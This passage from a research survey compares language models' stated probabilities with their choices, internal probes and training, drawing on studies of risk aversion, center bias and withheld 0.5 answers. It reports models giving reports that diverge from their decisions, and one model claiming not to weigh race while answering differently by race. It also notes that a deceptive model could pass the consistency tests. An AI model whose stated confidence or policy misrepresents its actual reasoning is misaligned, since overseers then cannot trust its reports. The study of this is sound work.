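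Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues measured such patterns in *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors* (2026). In their basic task, a model chooses between a sure number of tokens (points in a game) and a gamble with equal chances of 20 tokens and nothing. They varied the sure amount from 5 to 15 and recorded where the model switched from the gamble to the sure amount. Someone who cares only about the average payoff would gamble against a sure 9 and take a sure 10, so their switch point would be about 9.5. A lower switch point means that the model dislikes risk.

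OpenAI's full-size models have moved toward the neutral figure, from 7.57 for GPT-4.1 to 9.29 for GPT-5.1 and 9.49 for GPT-5.6. Mikaelson and colleagues conclude that newer models increasingly calculate the average payoff and act on it. When the older models rejected the better bet, most of them had written out the average payoff, nearly always correctly, and then given more weight to other details of the situation, so poor arithmetic doesn't explain their caution. Bini and colleagues saw the opposite trend in models from earlier years, whose preferences became more human as the models grew.

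A model's caution can also depend on whom it is deciding for and how much money is at stake. On the 20-token gamble, Claude Opus 5 switched at 9.10 when deciding for itself, at 7.98 when deciding for a person and at 9.48 when deciding for another AI. Kimi K3 switched at 9.60 for itself and 7.76 for a person, while GPT-5.6 stayed at 9.50 in all three cases. In gambles over dollars, which paid 50 percent more or less than their average, GPT-5.6 was risk-neutral when the average was $10 but gave up about 8 percent of the average payoff to avoid risk when it was $10 million. That share rose from about 5 to 15 percent for Opus 5 and from 10 to 24 percent for Claude Sonnet 5. Two smaller models, Qwen3 8B and Llama 4 Maverick, stayed close to risk-neutral throughout.

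People also become more cautious as real stakes rise, so the larger models may have learned this from text about people. Mikaelson and colleagues offer that explanation and another, that tuning taught these models to be careful when a decision matters. They can't distinguish between the two with their data.

When the choices came with realistic detail, Opus 5 was strongly cautious in six of thirteen scenarios, including one about how much autonomy an AI should have. Most other models treated nearly every scenario as an arithmetic problem, though GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.8 Flash became cautious about a teachers' pension fund. A single number for a model's risk attitude would therefore be little help in predicting its reports.

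Comparisons with people show the same variety. In *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave five models and 120 people a betting game. A coin is in one of ten boxes, some red and some blue, and the player bets on the color of that box. People bet about a quarter of their points when the split was 6 to 4, and much more when it was 9 to 1. The models adjusted their bets less. Gemini 1.5 Pro usually bet under 30 percent, while o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1 bet about 90 percent whatever the odds. By the measure Li and colleagues fitted to these bets, two of the five models were more risk-averse than people and three were less.

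### What that caution would do to a probability report

The calculation below uses these choices to predict reports. It assumes a credence of 0.8, the quadratic rule with payments on the same scale as the gamble, and a power function for the value of money, *u*(*x*) = *x*^*a*/*a*. The measured caution determines *a*, and the equation derived earlier for a risk-averse person then gives the best report.

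| Model and gamble | Measured caution | Report that would follow (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6, 20 tokens or nothing | Switches at 9.5 (neutral) | 80 |
| Opus 5, same gamble for a person | Switches at 7.98 | 77 |
| GPT-4.1, same gamble | Switches at 7.57 | 76 |
| GPT-5.6, average of $10 million | Gives up 8% of the average | 73 |
| Opus 5, average of $10 million | Gives up 15% | 69 |
| Sonnet 5, average of $10 million | Gives up 24% | 65 |

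At modest stakes, risk aversion of the measured size could lower a report of 80 to 76 or 77. Lowering it to 70 would require a promised prize of millions of dollars. Under the binarized rule, every row of the table would read 80, because the value of money no longer affects the report. If a model reported 70 under that rule for an $8 prize, risk aversion would be a poor explanation.

The calculation also assumes that one function describes all of a model's choices. Wang, Li and Chen (2025) tested that assumption in *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs* by fitting many such functions to the choices of six small models. The best function predicted 93.9 percent of choices for a tuned version of Llama 3.1, but only 69.6 percent for its base model and 60.1 percent for a reasoning model built on it. Guessing would get about half right if the model chose each option equally often. For models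 like the base and reasoning models, the numbers in the last column would mean little.

Mikaelson and colleagues collected choices but no probability reports, so their data don't show whether models that gamble cautiously also report cautiously. In studies of people, Danz and colleagues found that risk attitude did not predict reports, but Erkal and colleagues found that it did under the quadratic rule.

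Prompts that mention stakes provide some indirect evidence. The prompts that Schoenegger and colleagues tried included a promised tip and a claim that the forecast mattered a great deal personally. If models hedged against losses, such prompts should pull forecasts toward 50. Instead, forecasts averaged 16.0 points from 50 with the tip and 14.2 with the personal stakes, compared with 13.4 with the plain prompt. Mentioning a scoring rule gave 14.8. The differences are small and may be noise, but they are in the opposite direction from what hedging would produce.

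### A 50 that stands for no answer

Models sometimes report exactly 50 percent to avoid making a judgment. Arnold, Calvo and colleagues (2026) documented this in *Invisibilization as a Source of Probability Bias in Language Models*, using a variation on the urn task. The model sees a chip from the selected urn, and then another participant draws a chip from the same urn and announces its color. The model must state how reliable this participant is, as a number up to 1, before using the announcement to infer which urn was selected. The participant tells the truth 80 percent of the time, but the prompt leaves this out.

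Suppose 70 percent of the chips in the red urn are red, and 30 percent of the chips in the blue urn are red. A participant with a reliability of 0.8 announces "red" with probability 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.62 if the urn is red and 0.38 if it is blue, so the announcement is useful evidence. At a reliability of 0.5, both probabilities are 0.5 and the announcement is worthless, so writing 0.5 for the reliability discards that evidence.

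Arnold and colleagues ran the task 6,600 times, using ten combinations of an OpenAI or Anthropic model and a reasoning effort. They varied only the description of the participant, with 22 versions that included "another participant", left-handed, French and a Black male professor. Many answers were exactly 0.5, and nearly all the rest were above 0.6. At most 1.4 percent of answers in any setup fell in between.

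Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote 0.5 in 73 percent of sessions, and Opus 5 never did. GPT-5.6 Luna, at high reasoning effort, wrote 0.5 for 46 percent of participants described as Black and 9 percent of those described as white. When it wrote another number, it rated the Black participants as slightly more trustworthy (0.85 against 0.81).

These 0.5s are hard to interpret as credences. A model that seriously doubted some participants should doubt others a little less and write 0.55 or 0.6 for them, but almost none did. The evidence about honesty was also the same for everyone, yet even irrelevant details, such as being tall or left-handed, made 0.5 more common. The models described a policy in their explanations. Luna, for example, said it would not adjust for a Black professor's race, gender or profession, and then wrote 0.5. But a model that ignored a description should give the participant the same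 number as someone without one. In the most striking comparison, the model wrote 0.5 in 13 percent of sessions with an undescribed participant, 17 percent with a white elementary-school boy and 77 percent with a Black one.

The answers also don't look like center bias copied from people. Center bias moves an 80 part of the way to 50, so at least some answers would fall in the gap between 0.5 and 0.6. In Pittsburgh, center bias also depended on payment details, and the basic version of this task has no payment or score. An average would again hide the difference, since Luna's answers for Black participants average 0.69.

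The closest human habit is probably answering 50 on a survey to mean "no idea", and models could have copied it. Arnold and colleagues are still preparing a version of the task for people, so there are no human results to compare yet. The original prompt also defined 0.5 as "no information", which could have suggested the answer. Without that definition, answers of 0.5 became less common but still made up 11.7 percent of the total, and no answers fell between 0.5 and 0.6. Of the explanations listed earlier, trained caution fits best, because descriptions by race raised the rate of 0.5 answers most in several models. But all ten setups used tuned models, so the role of tuning is an inference.

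Telling the models to be careful made things worse. When Arnold and colleagues added that the participant's reports "are not always accurate", Luna at low effort lowered its trust only slightly in the cases it judged, from 0.83 to 0.77. But the share of its answers that were 0.5 rose from 34 to 72 percent for Black participants and from 13 to 37 percent for white participants.

They then raised the stakes by scoring the stated reliability with the quadratic rule over twelve rounds. When the model never learned whether the participant had told the truth, scoring mostly led to more answers of 0.5. Luna at low effort wrote 0.5 in at least 97 percent of first rounds and kept writing it to the end, whereas its unscored answers had averaged 0.81. Sonnet 5 and the larger OpenAI model also declined to judge in most sessions. Haiku 4.5 declined less often than before, and Opus 5 didn't change.

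Hedging may explain these scored answers, since 0.5 is the safe report under the quadratic rule. Wording also seems to matter. In a pilot, one model moved from 0.5 to 1.0 when a sentence warned that hedging toward 0.5 would lose points, so Arnold and colleagues removed the warning.

Showing the model after each round whether the report had been true helped, but not immediately. The two OpenAI models and Sonnet 5 still wrote 0.5 in 80 to 100 percent of first rounds. Over twelve rounds their trust rose to between 0.74 and 0.80, close to the true 0.8, and the gap between Black and white participants almost disappeared. The improvement therefore came from the participant's record, not from the score alone.

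The way Luna's trust rose suggests that a 0.5 can sometimes be a credence. Its updates followed Laplace's rule of succession, which estimates how often reports are true as (true reports + 1)/(all reports + 2). Before any reports, the formula gives exactly 0.5. After eleven reports, of which about 80 percent were true, it gives 0.75, and Luna's trust had reached 0.76 by the end. In the scored game, then, the first 0.5 worked like the credence of someone who knows nothing about the participant. The 0.5 did not work that way in the unscored game, where models mostly trusted strangers who had no description but withdrew that judgment when a description was added. The two cases can be told apart only by how the number responds to later evidence and to irrelevant words.

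Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 took part in both the gambling study and this one, which allows a rough check on whether the model that is more cautious with gambles also reports 0.5 more often. In the unscored task, Sonnet wrote 0.5 in 8 to 23 percent of sessions, depending on its reasoning effort, and Opus never did. Sonnet is also the more cautious of the two with dollar gambles, but the relationship reverses with tokens and realistic scenarios, where Opus is more cautious.

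## Comparing reports with choices and internal probabilities

The gambling studies recorded only models' choices, and the confidence studies only their reports, so neither shows whether the two agree. Some researchers have collected both from the same model about the same event, and others have compared reports with the network's internal probabilities. If a report only imitates how people talk, something else in the model should track its uncertainty better. For example, a model that writes "70 percent" because people often do might still act as if the event were nearly certain.

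A report can differ from a credence in two ways. It can leave out information, as when a model writes 95 both for answers that are always right and for answers that are right half the time. It can also be on the wrong scale, as when a credence of 0.8 is always reported as 70. A constant center bias affects only the scale, because anyone who knows its size can undo it. Most comparisons test for missing information, so a model could do well on them and still have a strong center bias.

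### Do choices contain information that reports leave out?

Yamin and colleagues tested this on four medical tasks. Two used real records of patients who might have structural heart disease or diabetes. The other two used networks of causes and symptoms built by a pediatrics expert, one for fever and one for crying. For each of 200 patients per task, they asked a model how likely the condition was. In a separate conversation, so that the model's report couldn't influence its decision, they asked it to diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer.

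The first test by Yamin and colleagues checks whether a model's decision helps predict the outcome once its report is known. Suppose a model reports a 30 percent chance of a disease for each of a hundred patients and diagnoses it in twenty of them. If the reports reflect all the evidence about the disease that the model used, the disease should be about as common in those twenty as in the other eighty. If it is more common, the decisions drew on evidence that the reports left out. They prove that any agent, whatever its goals, passes the test if its credence equals its report and it leans toward the action it expects to be better. The proof extends to risk-averse agents, so caution can't explain a failure.

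Every model failed the test on every task. To measure the gap, Yamin and colleagues trained a statistical model to predict who was ill, first from the report alone and then from the report and the decision together. The table shows how much adding the decision reduced the squared error of those predictions.

| Model | Average over four tasks (%) | Heart disease only (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high reasoning effort | 4.9 | 9.9 |
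| DeepSeek-R1 | 5.1 | 22.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning effort | 6.2 | 18.4 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 15.2 | 14.6 |

On average, the gaps are small for the stronger models, but they can vary a lot between tasks. DeepSeek-R1 had the largest gap of any model on heart disease, but on the other three tasks its decisions added almost nothing.

Rounding is too small an effect to explain this kind of gap. A report of 70 can stand for several different credences that the decisions might still distinguish, but rounding to the nearest ten adds only about 0.0008 to the average squared error, which is typically 0.1 or 0.2 for predictions of yes-or-no events. Undoing the rounding would therefore reduce the error by less than one percent. A simple center bias isn't the cause either, because the models still failed after Yamin and colleagues corrected the scale of the reports by fitting them to the actual outcomes.

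A more mundane explanation is that the model forms a somewhat different opinion in each conversation. Smolin and Wilder found that the reasoning a model happens to write can shift its answer. If a model's credence varies between 0.2 and 0.4, its report and its decision are two noisy readings of it, which together predict better than either alone. The proof assumes that the credence is the same in both conversations, so a failure could mean that the reports omit something or just that the credence isn't stable.

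The second test checks whether decisions change with reports. It is needed because a model that reports random numbers and takes random actions passes the first test. As the reported probability rises, the model should shift toward actions that make more sense for a sick patient. Yamin and colleagues sorted the reports from lowest to highest into five groups and looked for any way of valuing the three actions that would make the average value rise from each group to the next. The average clearly rose in nine of the sixteen combinations of model and task. In six, the evidence was compatible with no rise, and in the remaining one, Llama 4 Scout on the fever task, the average moved in the wrong direction.

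A model that turned every 0.8 into 70 and every 0.2 into 30 would pass both tests, because its reports would keep their order and information. The prompt that announced squared-error scoring doesn't help detect this distortion, because Yamin and colleagues measured only how far it moved the reports, not whether it moved them toward or away from 50.

They also checked whether the reported probabilities were consistent with each other. When the prompt doesn't give a patient's age, the probability that the patient is ill should equal the average of the probabilities for each age group, weighted by how likely each group is. The models usually violated this by much more than a statistical model trained on the data did. Doing well on the decision tests didn't predict doing well on this one, so a model's reports can guide its decisions without being coherent.

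### Decisions with a known threshold

Choices can reveal the scale of a model's reports if the prompt fixes the probability at which acting becomes worthwhile. Smolin and Wilder did this in three settings: screening patients for kidney disease, playing Werewolf, and predicting the results of social science experiments. They gave each model sixteen prompts about each of 500 cases per setting. In some prompts they asked for a probability, and in others they asked for a decision and expressed the same threshold in different ways. For example, they might tell the model to act if the chance is above 20 percent, offer it a bet that wins four points or loses one, or describe a missed case as four times as bad as a false alarm. In all three examples, the model should act when its credence is above 0.2.

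Smolin and Wilder's method puts the inferred belief on the same scale as the model's reports, so it estimates the report at which a model starts to act. Suppose a model has a center bias and reports a weighted average of its credence and 50 percent, with two thirds of the weight on its credence. It would report a credence of 20 percent as 30 percent, so when told to act above 20 percent, it would seem to act only above 30. Of the three models whose thresholds they plotted, GPT-5.6 Terra came closest to the instructed ones, which suggests that its reports and decisions use roughly the same scale.

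Weaker models, such as Gemma 3 4B and Qwen3 32B, missed the thresholds by amounts that varied with the wording. They often required a higher probability when the prompt described a bet. Center bias can't explain that, because the wording of the decision doesn't change the probability the model reports. Smolin and Wilder note that risk aversion might explain it.

For the best models, a single reported number also predicted the model's other answers over 90 percent as well as everything else the model had said about the case. Such a report is very unlikely to be only a style of speaking, unless the model's decisions follow the same style.

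### Finding the point where decisions switch

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, inferred a model's belief directly from a series of decisions and compared it with the probability the model reported under a scoring rule. They showed the model a table of past cases, each with up to five yes-or-no features and an outcome, and then a new case. In one prompt, they asked for the probability of a positive outcome, stated the quadratic scoring rule and explained that an honest report earns the highest expected score. In nine other prompts, they asked the model to label the new case positive or negative, given the penalty for each kind of mistake.

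Let *F* be the cost of wrongly choosing positive and *M* the cost of wrongly choosing negative. For someone with credence *p*, positive costs (1 − *p*)*F* on average and negative costs *pM*, so positive is the better choice when

*p* > *F*/(*F* + *M*).

Sun and colleagues set the costs so that this threshold ran from 0.1 to 0.9. A model with a credence of 0.64 should choose positive at every threshold up to 0.6 and negative from 0.7 on. The switch shows that its credence lies between 0.6 and 0.7, even if it never writes a probability.

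The quadratic rule is equivalent to a bundle of such decisions. Suppose that the penalty is *t* for a wrong positive and 1 − *t* for a wrong negative, and that someone who reports *r* chooses positive whenever *t* is below *r*. If the outcome is negative, their total penalty over all thresholds is the integral of *t* from 0 to *r*, which is *r*²/2. If it is positive, the total is (1 − *r*)²/2. These are half the squared errors that the quadratic rule penalizes, so a rational agent's report should equal its switch point.

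A set of nine decisions reveals a belief only if it contains at most one switch, from positive to negative. The table gives the percentage of sets that met this condition. Random answers would meet it about 2 percent of the time, because 10 of the 512 possible sequences qualify.

| Model and reasoning effort | No features (%) | One feature (%) | Three features (%) | Five features (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
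| GPT-5.5, medium | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, high | 100 | 100 | 100 | 98.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, high | 100 | 100 | 100 | 95.5 |
| GPT-5.5, none | 85.3 | 82.0 | 90.2 | 84.1 |
| Llama 4, with reasoning | 100 | 93.9 | 87.8 | 56.3 |
| Qwen 3.6, none | 71.4 | 58.8 | 45.3 | 44.5 |

For the first three models, reports and switch points matched closely. They matched less well for Llama 4 and Qwen 3.6, and for GPT-5.5 when it didn't reason first. The comparison makes the weaker models look better than they should because it leaves out the sets with more than one switch.

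The version with no features closely resembles the Pittsburgh task. The model sees fifty outcomes, perhaps forty of them positive, and reports a probability under the quadratic rule. With reasoning, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 made no costly errors in either reports or decisions, which tightly limits their center bias. When 46 of the 50 outcomes are positive, an average report below 90 would imply the wrong label at the 0.9 threshold, and Sun and colleagues would have counted that as an error. A report of 90 or above has moved at most 2 of the 42 points from 92 toward 50, so the weight on 50 is at most about 0.05. It was 0.22 for the Pittsburgh students with full payment details.

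This is the best evidence so far that strong models don't share the students' bias, but their task differed from the students' in important ways. The students could see their exact chances of winning change with the slider, while the models were given only a formula. The models also had to count outcomes, so they may have treated the question as arithmetic.

When models didn't reason, their reported probabilities would often have led to better decisions than the ones they made. Sun and colleagues measured losses as a share of the largest possible loss. With three features, Qwen 3.6 lost 0.149 on average. It would have lost only 0.017 by acting on its own reports, so nearly all of the loss came from decisions that didn't match them. When the prompt gave GPT-5.5 the probability, the model still chose the wrong action in 10 to 13 percent of cases without reasoning, and almost never with it.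 Many mismatches are therefore mistakes in the choices, and a researcher who treats choices as the true belief will mistake arithmetic errors for beliefs. When a model does reason, its choices can be better than its reports. With five features, Gemini 3.5 Flash at high reasoning effort lost 0.016, but would have lost 0.026 by acting on its reports.

Sun and colleagues also trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, on a weather task, rewarding either accurate probability reports or good decisions. Rewarding accurate reports cut the loss from inaccurate reports by 0.125, but it cut the loss from poor decisions, which the model made in separate conversations, by only 0.024. Rewarding good decisions cut the decision loss by 0.184 and the report loss by 0.020. At least in a small model, then, decisions needn't depend on the probability the model would report.

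### Bets that disagree with beliefs

Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025), in *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions In Large Language Models*, found much larger disagreements. They asked seven models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, about open questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, and measured each model's belief both from its stated probability and from its token probabilities. They then showed the model the market's probability and asked it to place a bet. A bet counted as consistent if it was on the side that was underpriced according to the model's own belief.

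No model bet in line with its beliefs more than 79 percent of the time, and the GPT models often bet against their beliefs in a majority of cases. Most models' bets were further from the best ones than placing no bet would have been, at least when the prompt asked them to maximize the logarithm of their money. Yet the bets were consistent across goals, with a correlation of about 0.85 to 0.90 between their directions when Pal and colleagues changed the goal from logarithmic to ordinary winnings.

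So the models followed some stable rule other than the intended one. They may have bet on whichever outcome they considered more likely, regardless of the price. A model with a credence of 0.6 should bet against an event that the market prices at 0.8, but an instruction to bet in line with its beliefs could easily lead it to bet on the event. Pal and colleagues found that most of the models could bet correctly on simple cases such as a fair coin, but a coin wouldn't expose this mistake because neither side is more likely. The prompt also called the market fair, and a model that took this literally might replace its own estimate with the market's and have no reason to prefer either side.

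Another experiment by Pal and colleagues shows how much the result depends on how belief is measured. They told models that their answers were wrong and recorded whether the models stuck to them. A score of 1 means that models always defended confident answers more often than doubtful ones, and −1 means the opposite. On one set of factual questions, Llama 3.1 8B's choices scored 0.64 when the researchers measured confidence by agreement among repeated answers, but the same choices scored −0.89 when they used token probabilities.

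These models are old. Smolin and Wilder, as well as Sun and colleagues, found agreement in newer models, which suggests that the problem has shrunk.

The size of a model's bet can also indicate how likely its prediction is to be right. Todasco (2025), in *Going All-In on LLM Accuracy*, had three models predict whether six other models would answer math and logic questions correctly, and stake between 1 and 100,000 units of a fictional currency on each prediction. Predictions with stakes up to 1,000 were right 74 percent of the time, while 168 of the 170 with stakes of 40,000 or more were right. Todasco didn't ask the models for probabilities, so the pilot doesn't show whether stakes are more informative than reported probabilities.

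### Choices can be imitated too

If models learn to report probabilities by copying people, they may have learned to make choices the same way. Many texts describe people who are fairly sure of something and bet accordingly. A model that simulated such a person well would make choices that fit its reports, and would pass both tests used by Yamin and colleagues, who acknowledge that passing shows only that the data are consistent with the reported credence, and that a sophisticated deceiver could pass too. Wilder adds in *do llms have beliefs* that any behavior is compatible with sufficiently bizarre beliefs and preferences, so choices reveal nothing unless we assume some standard of sensible behavior.

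If a model also chose flatter gambles, that wouldn't show whether it was copying people or really unsure. Many of the people in Danz and colleagues' follow-up preferred flatter gambles, so a model that faithfully copied people would choose them as well as reporting less extreme probabilities. A model that was really unsure would do the same.

Imitation is a weaker explanation for a model's success on tasks that people would do badly. Few people could read a table of fifty outcomes, then make nine decisions that switch at exactly the right threshold, and do this for 49 different probabilities. GPT-5.5 did, so it wasn't copying a typical respondent. But the task requires only calculating a fraction and making a comparison, so the model's success is better evidence of good calculation than of a credence.

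The stakes in Todasco's study seem to reflect both imitation and credence. Each round had 150 predictions, and the bankroll was much too small to cover the maximum stake on all of them. To maximize its expected balance, a model should have put the maximum on its surest predictions and next to nothing on the rest. Most stakes were moderate, as a careful human bettor's might be. The models may have learned that pattern from people, but they couldn't have placed the big stakes so accurately without telling easy questions from hard ones.

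### Token probabilities and repeated answers

Researchers can also estimate a model's confidence without asking for it, either by looking up the probability the model gave to its answer or by asking the question several times and counting how often the answers agree. Studies differ on whether either method beats a stated number. *Are Large Language Models More Honest in Their Probabilistic or Verbalized Confidence?* (2024) found that token-based confidence in two early OpenAI models fell sharply on unfamiliar questions, as it should, while verbalized confidence stayed too high. According to *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026), other studies favored verbalized confidence or repeated answers, and which method does best can depend on the measure, even when the model's answers are the same. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*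 (2026) points out that most benchmarks use only one wording to ask for confidence.

Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé (2026), in *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, show that the rank of a confidence-estimation method can depend heavily on how its accuracy curve is drawn. They compared several methods on four text-classification tasks by discarding the least confident answers and plotting the accuracy of the rest. One method, agreement among four answers, has only a few possible values, so its curve has few actual points. It ranked first of five methods when they joined the points with straight lines, and last when they correctly used steps.

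The next table gives two of their other measures for Qwen3-32B. The first is the chance that a right answer gets higher confidence than a wrong one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. The second is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, where lower is better.

| Source of confidence | Telling right from wrong | Gap from accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Average of several stated numbers | 0.678 | 0.238 |
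| Stated number, weighted by digit probabilities | 0.670 | 0.234 |
| Stated number | 0.661 | 0.235 |
| Token probability of the answer | 0.623 | 0.283 |
| Agreement among four answers | 0.573 | 0.296 |
| Random numbers | 0.482 | 0.223 |

The stated number beat both the token probability and the agreement among answers, which is hard to explain if stating it is only a verbal habit. The stated number was still a poor measure, and random numbers had a smaller gap from accuracy than any other method in the table.

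The second row weights each digit the model might have written by its probability. Suppose the model writes 95, but gave the first digit a 0.8 probability of being 9 and 0.2 of being 8, and the second digit a 0.9 probability of being 5 and 0.1 of being 8. The weighted value is 10 × 8.8 + 5.3 = 93.3. On each task, Qwen3-32B wrote at most 12 different numbers, while the weighting produced between 630 and 2,227. The weighting also reduced the share of answers that had to be discarded to reach 98 percent accuracy on a set of movie reviews, from 39.7 percent with the stated numbers to 28.1 percent.

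The weighted number is no less centered, though. If a model would write 80 two thirds of the time and 50 otherwise, the weighted value is 70 every time. The method averages the reports the model might have given, so it keeps any bias they share.

Reports from small models look less informative. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) notes that tuned models with 3 to 9 billion parameters state nearly maximum confidence more than 90 percent of the time, whether or not they are right. It also notes that the spread of their token probabilities separates right answers from wrong ones much better than their stated confidence does. For these models, it seems about right to describe a report as a style of speaking.

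Repeated reports may also say something about where center bias comes from. Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, asked models to judge the same events many times. The judgments varied most when their average was in the middle of the scale and least near the ends, as people's do. Zhu and Griffiths link this to a theory of human judgment, the Bayesian Sampler, in which people estimate a probability by bringing a few cases to mind and then correcting for how few there were. Suppose someone imagines *n* cases, and the correction adds one case for the event and one against. For an event with probability *p*, the average report is

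(*np* + 1)/(*n* + 2).

With four cases, a probability of 0.8 becomes 4.2/6 = 0.70. This is the reporting formula with a weight of two thirds. If a model worked this way, its center bias would be a side effect of estimating, not a result of hedging or copying.

The evidence for this is weak. Answers on any bounded scale have less room to vary near the ends, and a model that copied human answers would produce the same curve. The theory also doesn't explain why a model would report 70 when the prompt states 80, since the model then has nothing to estimate.

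### Reading confidence from a network's activity

Probes usually do better than reports. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) found that probes beat verbalized confidence in all three domains it tested, though only modestly in mathematics. In *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026), a reasoning model stated 90 percent confidence in a wrong factual answer. A probe that used the network's activity just before the answer had a much smaller average gap between confidence and accuracy than the model's stated confidence did.

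The reports in these studies are too high, so the probes' lower numbers are closer to the middle of the scale. We would expect the opposite if models had sharp credences and shaded their reports toward 50. This pattern may not hold for urns, because a model's confidence in its own answer differs from a probability stated in the prompt. None of these studies compares a probe with a model's reports of a stated probability.

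Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, investigated why reported confidence differs from accuracy. They had small models answer each question 50 times to measure how often they were right, then trained one probe to predict this accuracy and another to predict stated confidence. In Qwen2.5 7B, the first probe's output correlated with accuracy at 0.80. Each probe corresponds to a direction in the network's activity, and the two directions were almost perpendicular. Miao and Ungar conclude that the network contains a good estimate of its accuracy but does not use it when reporting confidence.

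Pushing a network's activity along the direction for stated confidence changed its reports. Llama 3.1 8B's average on mathematics questions ranged from 18 to 86 percent, depending on the strength of the push. Perpendicular directions are weak evidence that the two signals are unrelated, because two probes can use different directions and still make similar predictions. A second method, which compared average activity on high and low cases, gave a weak positive relation when the model only rated its confidence and a strong negative one when it solved the problem at the same time.

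A more basic objection is that probes bring in information from outside the model. Yamin and colleagues point out that researchers train probes on correct labels, so it is unclear whether a probe's output is a belief of the model. A probe might learn that a certain pattern of activity occurs with questions about obscure rivers, which the model usually gets wrong. The probe would then predict errors well because of the labels the researcher supplied, even if the model itself had no expectation of being wrong.

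The labels also make the comparison unfair, because training fits the probe's numbers to actual accuracy and the model's reports get no such correction. Researchers could fit the reports to the same labels, for example by replacing every 95 with the share of those answers that were right. This would remove much of the gap between reports and accuracy, but it couldn't separate right answers from wrong ones that also got a 95. A probe's advantage in separating right answers from wrong ones is therefore better evidence than its advantage in calibration. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* also found that the probe stayed well calibrated on benchmarks it hadn't been trained on. This is better evidence too, because labels from one set of questions are less likely to reveal the answers to another.

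Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, avoided outside labels by studying the internal activity that produces the report. Their main model, Gemma 3 27B, answered trivia questions and then rated its confidence. They copied the activity at the line break just after an answer the model had rated with low confidence to the same point after an answer it had rated with high confidence. The rating fell, although the question and answer hadn't changed. The reverse swap raised the rating, and swaps between answers with similar ratings had no such effect. The activity at the line break also predicted the ratings better than token probabilities alone did.

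So the model had evaluated its answer before the prompt reached the request for a rating, and the rating drew on that evaluation. This meets Herrmann and Levinstein's requirement that a model must use a state for it to count as belief-like. Training a probe on correct answers doesn't show that the model uses the state. The result is strong evidence against the view that verbalized confidence is only a phrase that fits the context. But it doesn't show whose confidence the state represents, because the swaps would have come out the same way if the network had learned to estimate how sure a typical person would sound about a given answer and stored that estimate at the line break.

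## Tracing the patterns to training

The swaps in Gemma 3 27B showed that a stored evaluation drives the model's stated confidence, but not how the network came to store it. According to the copying explanation, models shade and round their reports because people do so in the training text, and models trained on different text would not. The cleanest test would be to train a model twice, once on ordinary text and once on text without people's rounding and hedging. Nobody seems to have done this, and training even one large model is very expensive.

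Researchers instead use methods that require fewer resources. They compare a base model with its tuned version, tune the same base model on different data, search the training text for documents that influenced an answer, or describe human behavior in the prompt and see whether the model adopts it.

Comparing base and tuned models helps to separate copying from trained caution. If a model picked up center bias from its pretraining text, the base model should already have it, whereas trained caution should appear only after tuning. But tuning data also contains answers that people wrote, so a model can learn to copy people at either stage. A base model may also have learned the bias but not show it because it doesn't understand the question.

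### Biases before and after tuning

Early evidence pointed to tuning. In *Instructed to Bias*, Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2023) tested several models for the certainty effect, people's tendency to accept a lower average payoff in exchange for a sure gain. People choosing between a 20 percent chance of $4,000 and a 25 percent chance of $3,000 tend to pick the first, which is worth $50 more on average. But when the choice is between an 80 percent chance of $4,000 and a certain $3,000, they tend to take the sure gain, although the gamble is worth $200 more on average.

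The score in the table is the increase in how often a model chose the $3,000 option once that option became certain. A score of 1 would be a complete switch, and a negative score means the model moved in the opposite direction from people. The OLMo figures come from a later paper, *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky, 2025).

| Model family | Base model | Tuned model |
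|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 0.00 | 0.67 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.03 | 0.29 |
| T5 | 0.09 | 0.17 |
| OLMo 7B | 0.00 | −0.13 |

The first three rows suggest that tuning creates or amplifies the bias. However, a base model that chose at random would also score zero, so a base model's low score may only mean that it couldn't do the task. OLMo also complicates this reading, because tuning pushed it away from the human pattern.

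The 2025 study used this difference between T5 and OLMo to test whether the base model or the tuning data determines which biases appear. Itzhak and colleagues tuned each base model on its original tuning data and on the other model's. They repeated each combination with three random seeds, which change details such as the order of the training examples, and scored the resulting models on 32 biases. If the tuning data were the source, models that shared it should have similar biases.

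Models that shared a base model had more similar biases than models that shared tuning data. Itzhak and colleagues measured this with a silhouette score, which runs from −1 to 1 and is high when members of a group resemble each other more than they resemble outsiders. Grouping by base model scored 0.104, grouping by tuning data 0.028 and grouping at random 0.014. On the certainty effect, most versions of OLMo stayed negative and most versions of T5 stayed positive, whichever data they were tuned on. Versions of Llama 2 and Mistral tuned by other developers also grouped by base model.

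These scores don't measure what percentage of a model's bias comes from its base model. A silhouette score of 0.104 is low in absolute terms, so the groups overlapped a lot. When Itzhak and colleagues compared answers to individual scenarios instead of averages for each bias, the tuning data also had a detectable effect (0.034, against 0.066 for the base model). Chance affected the results too. Bias scores averaged over three seeds correlated at only 0.49 for OLMo and 0.59 for T5 with those of the developers' own tuned models, though part of that gap may come from the tuning method, which used less compute.

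Itzhak and colleagues try to reconcile this with the 2023 results by suggesting that pretraining creates a latent bias and tuning brings it out. That is reasonable, but they assume the latent bias in their causal diagram and don't observe it. T5 and OLMo also have different architectures, so "base model" here covers both the network's design and the text it learned from.

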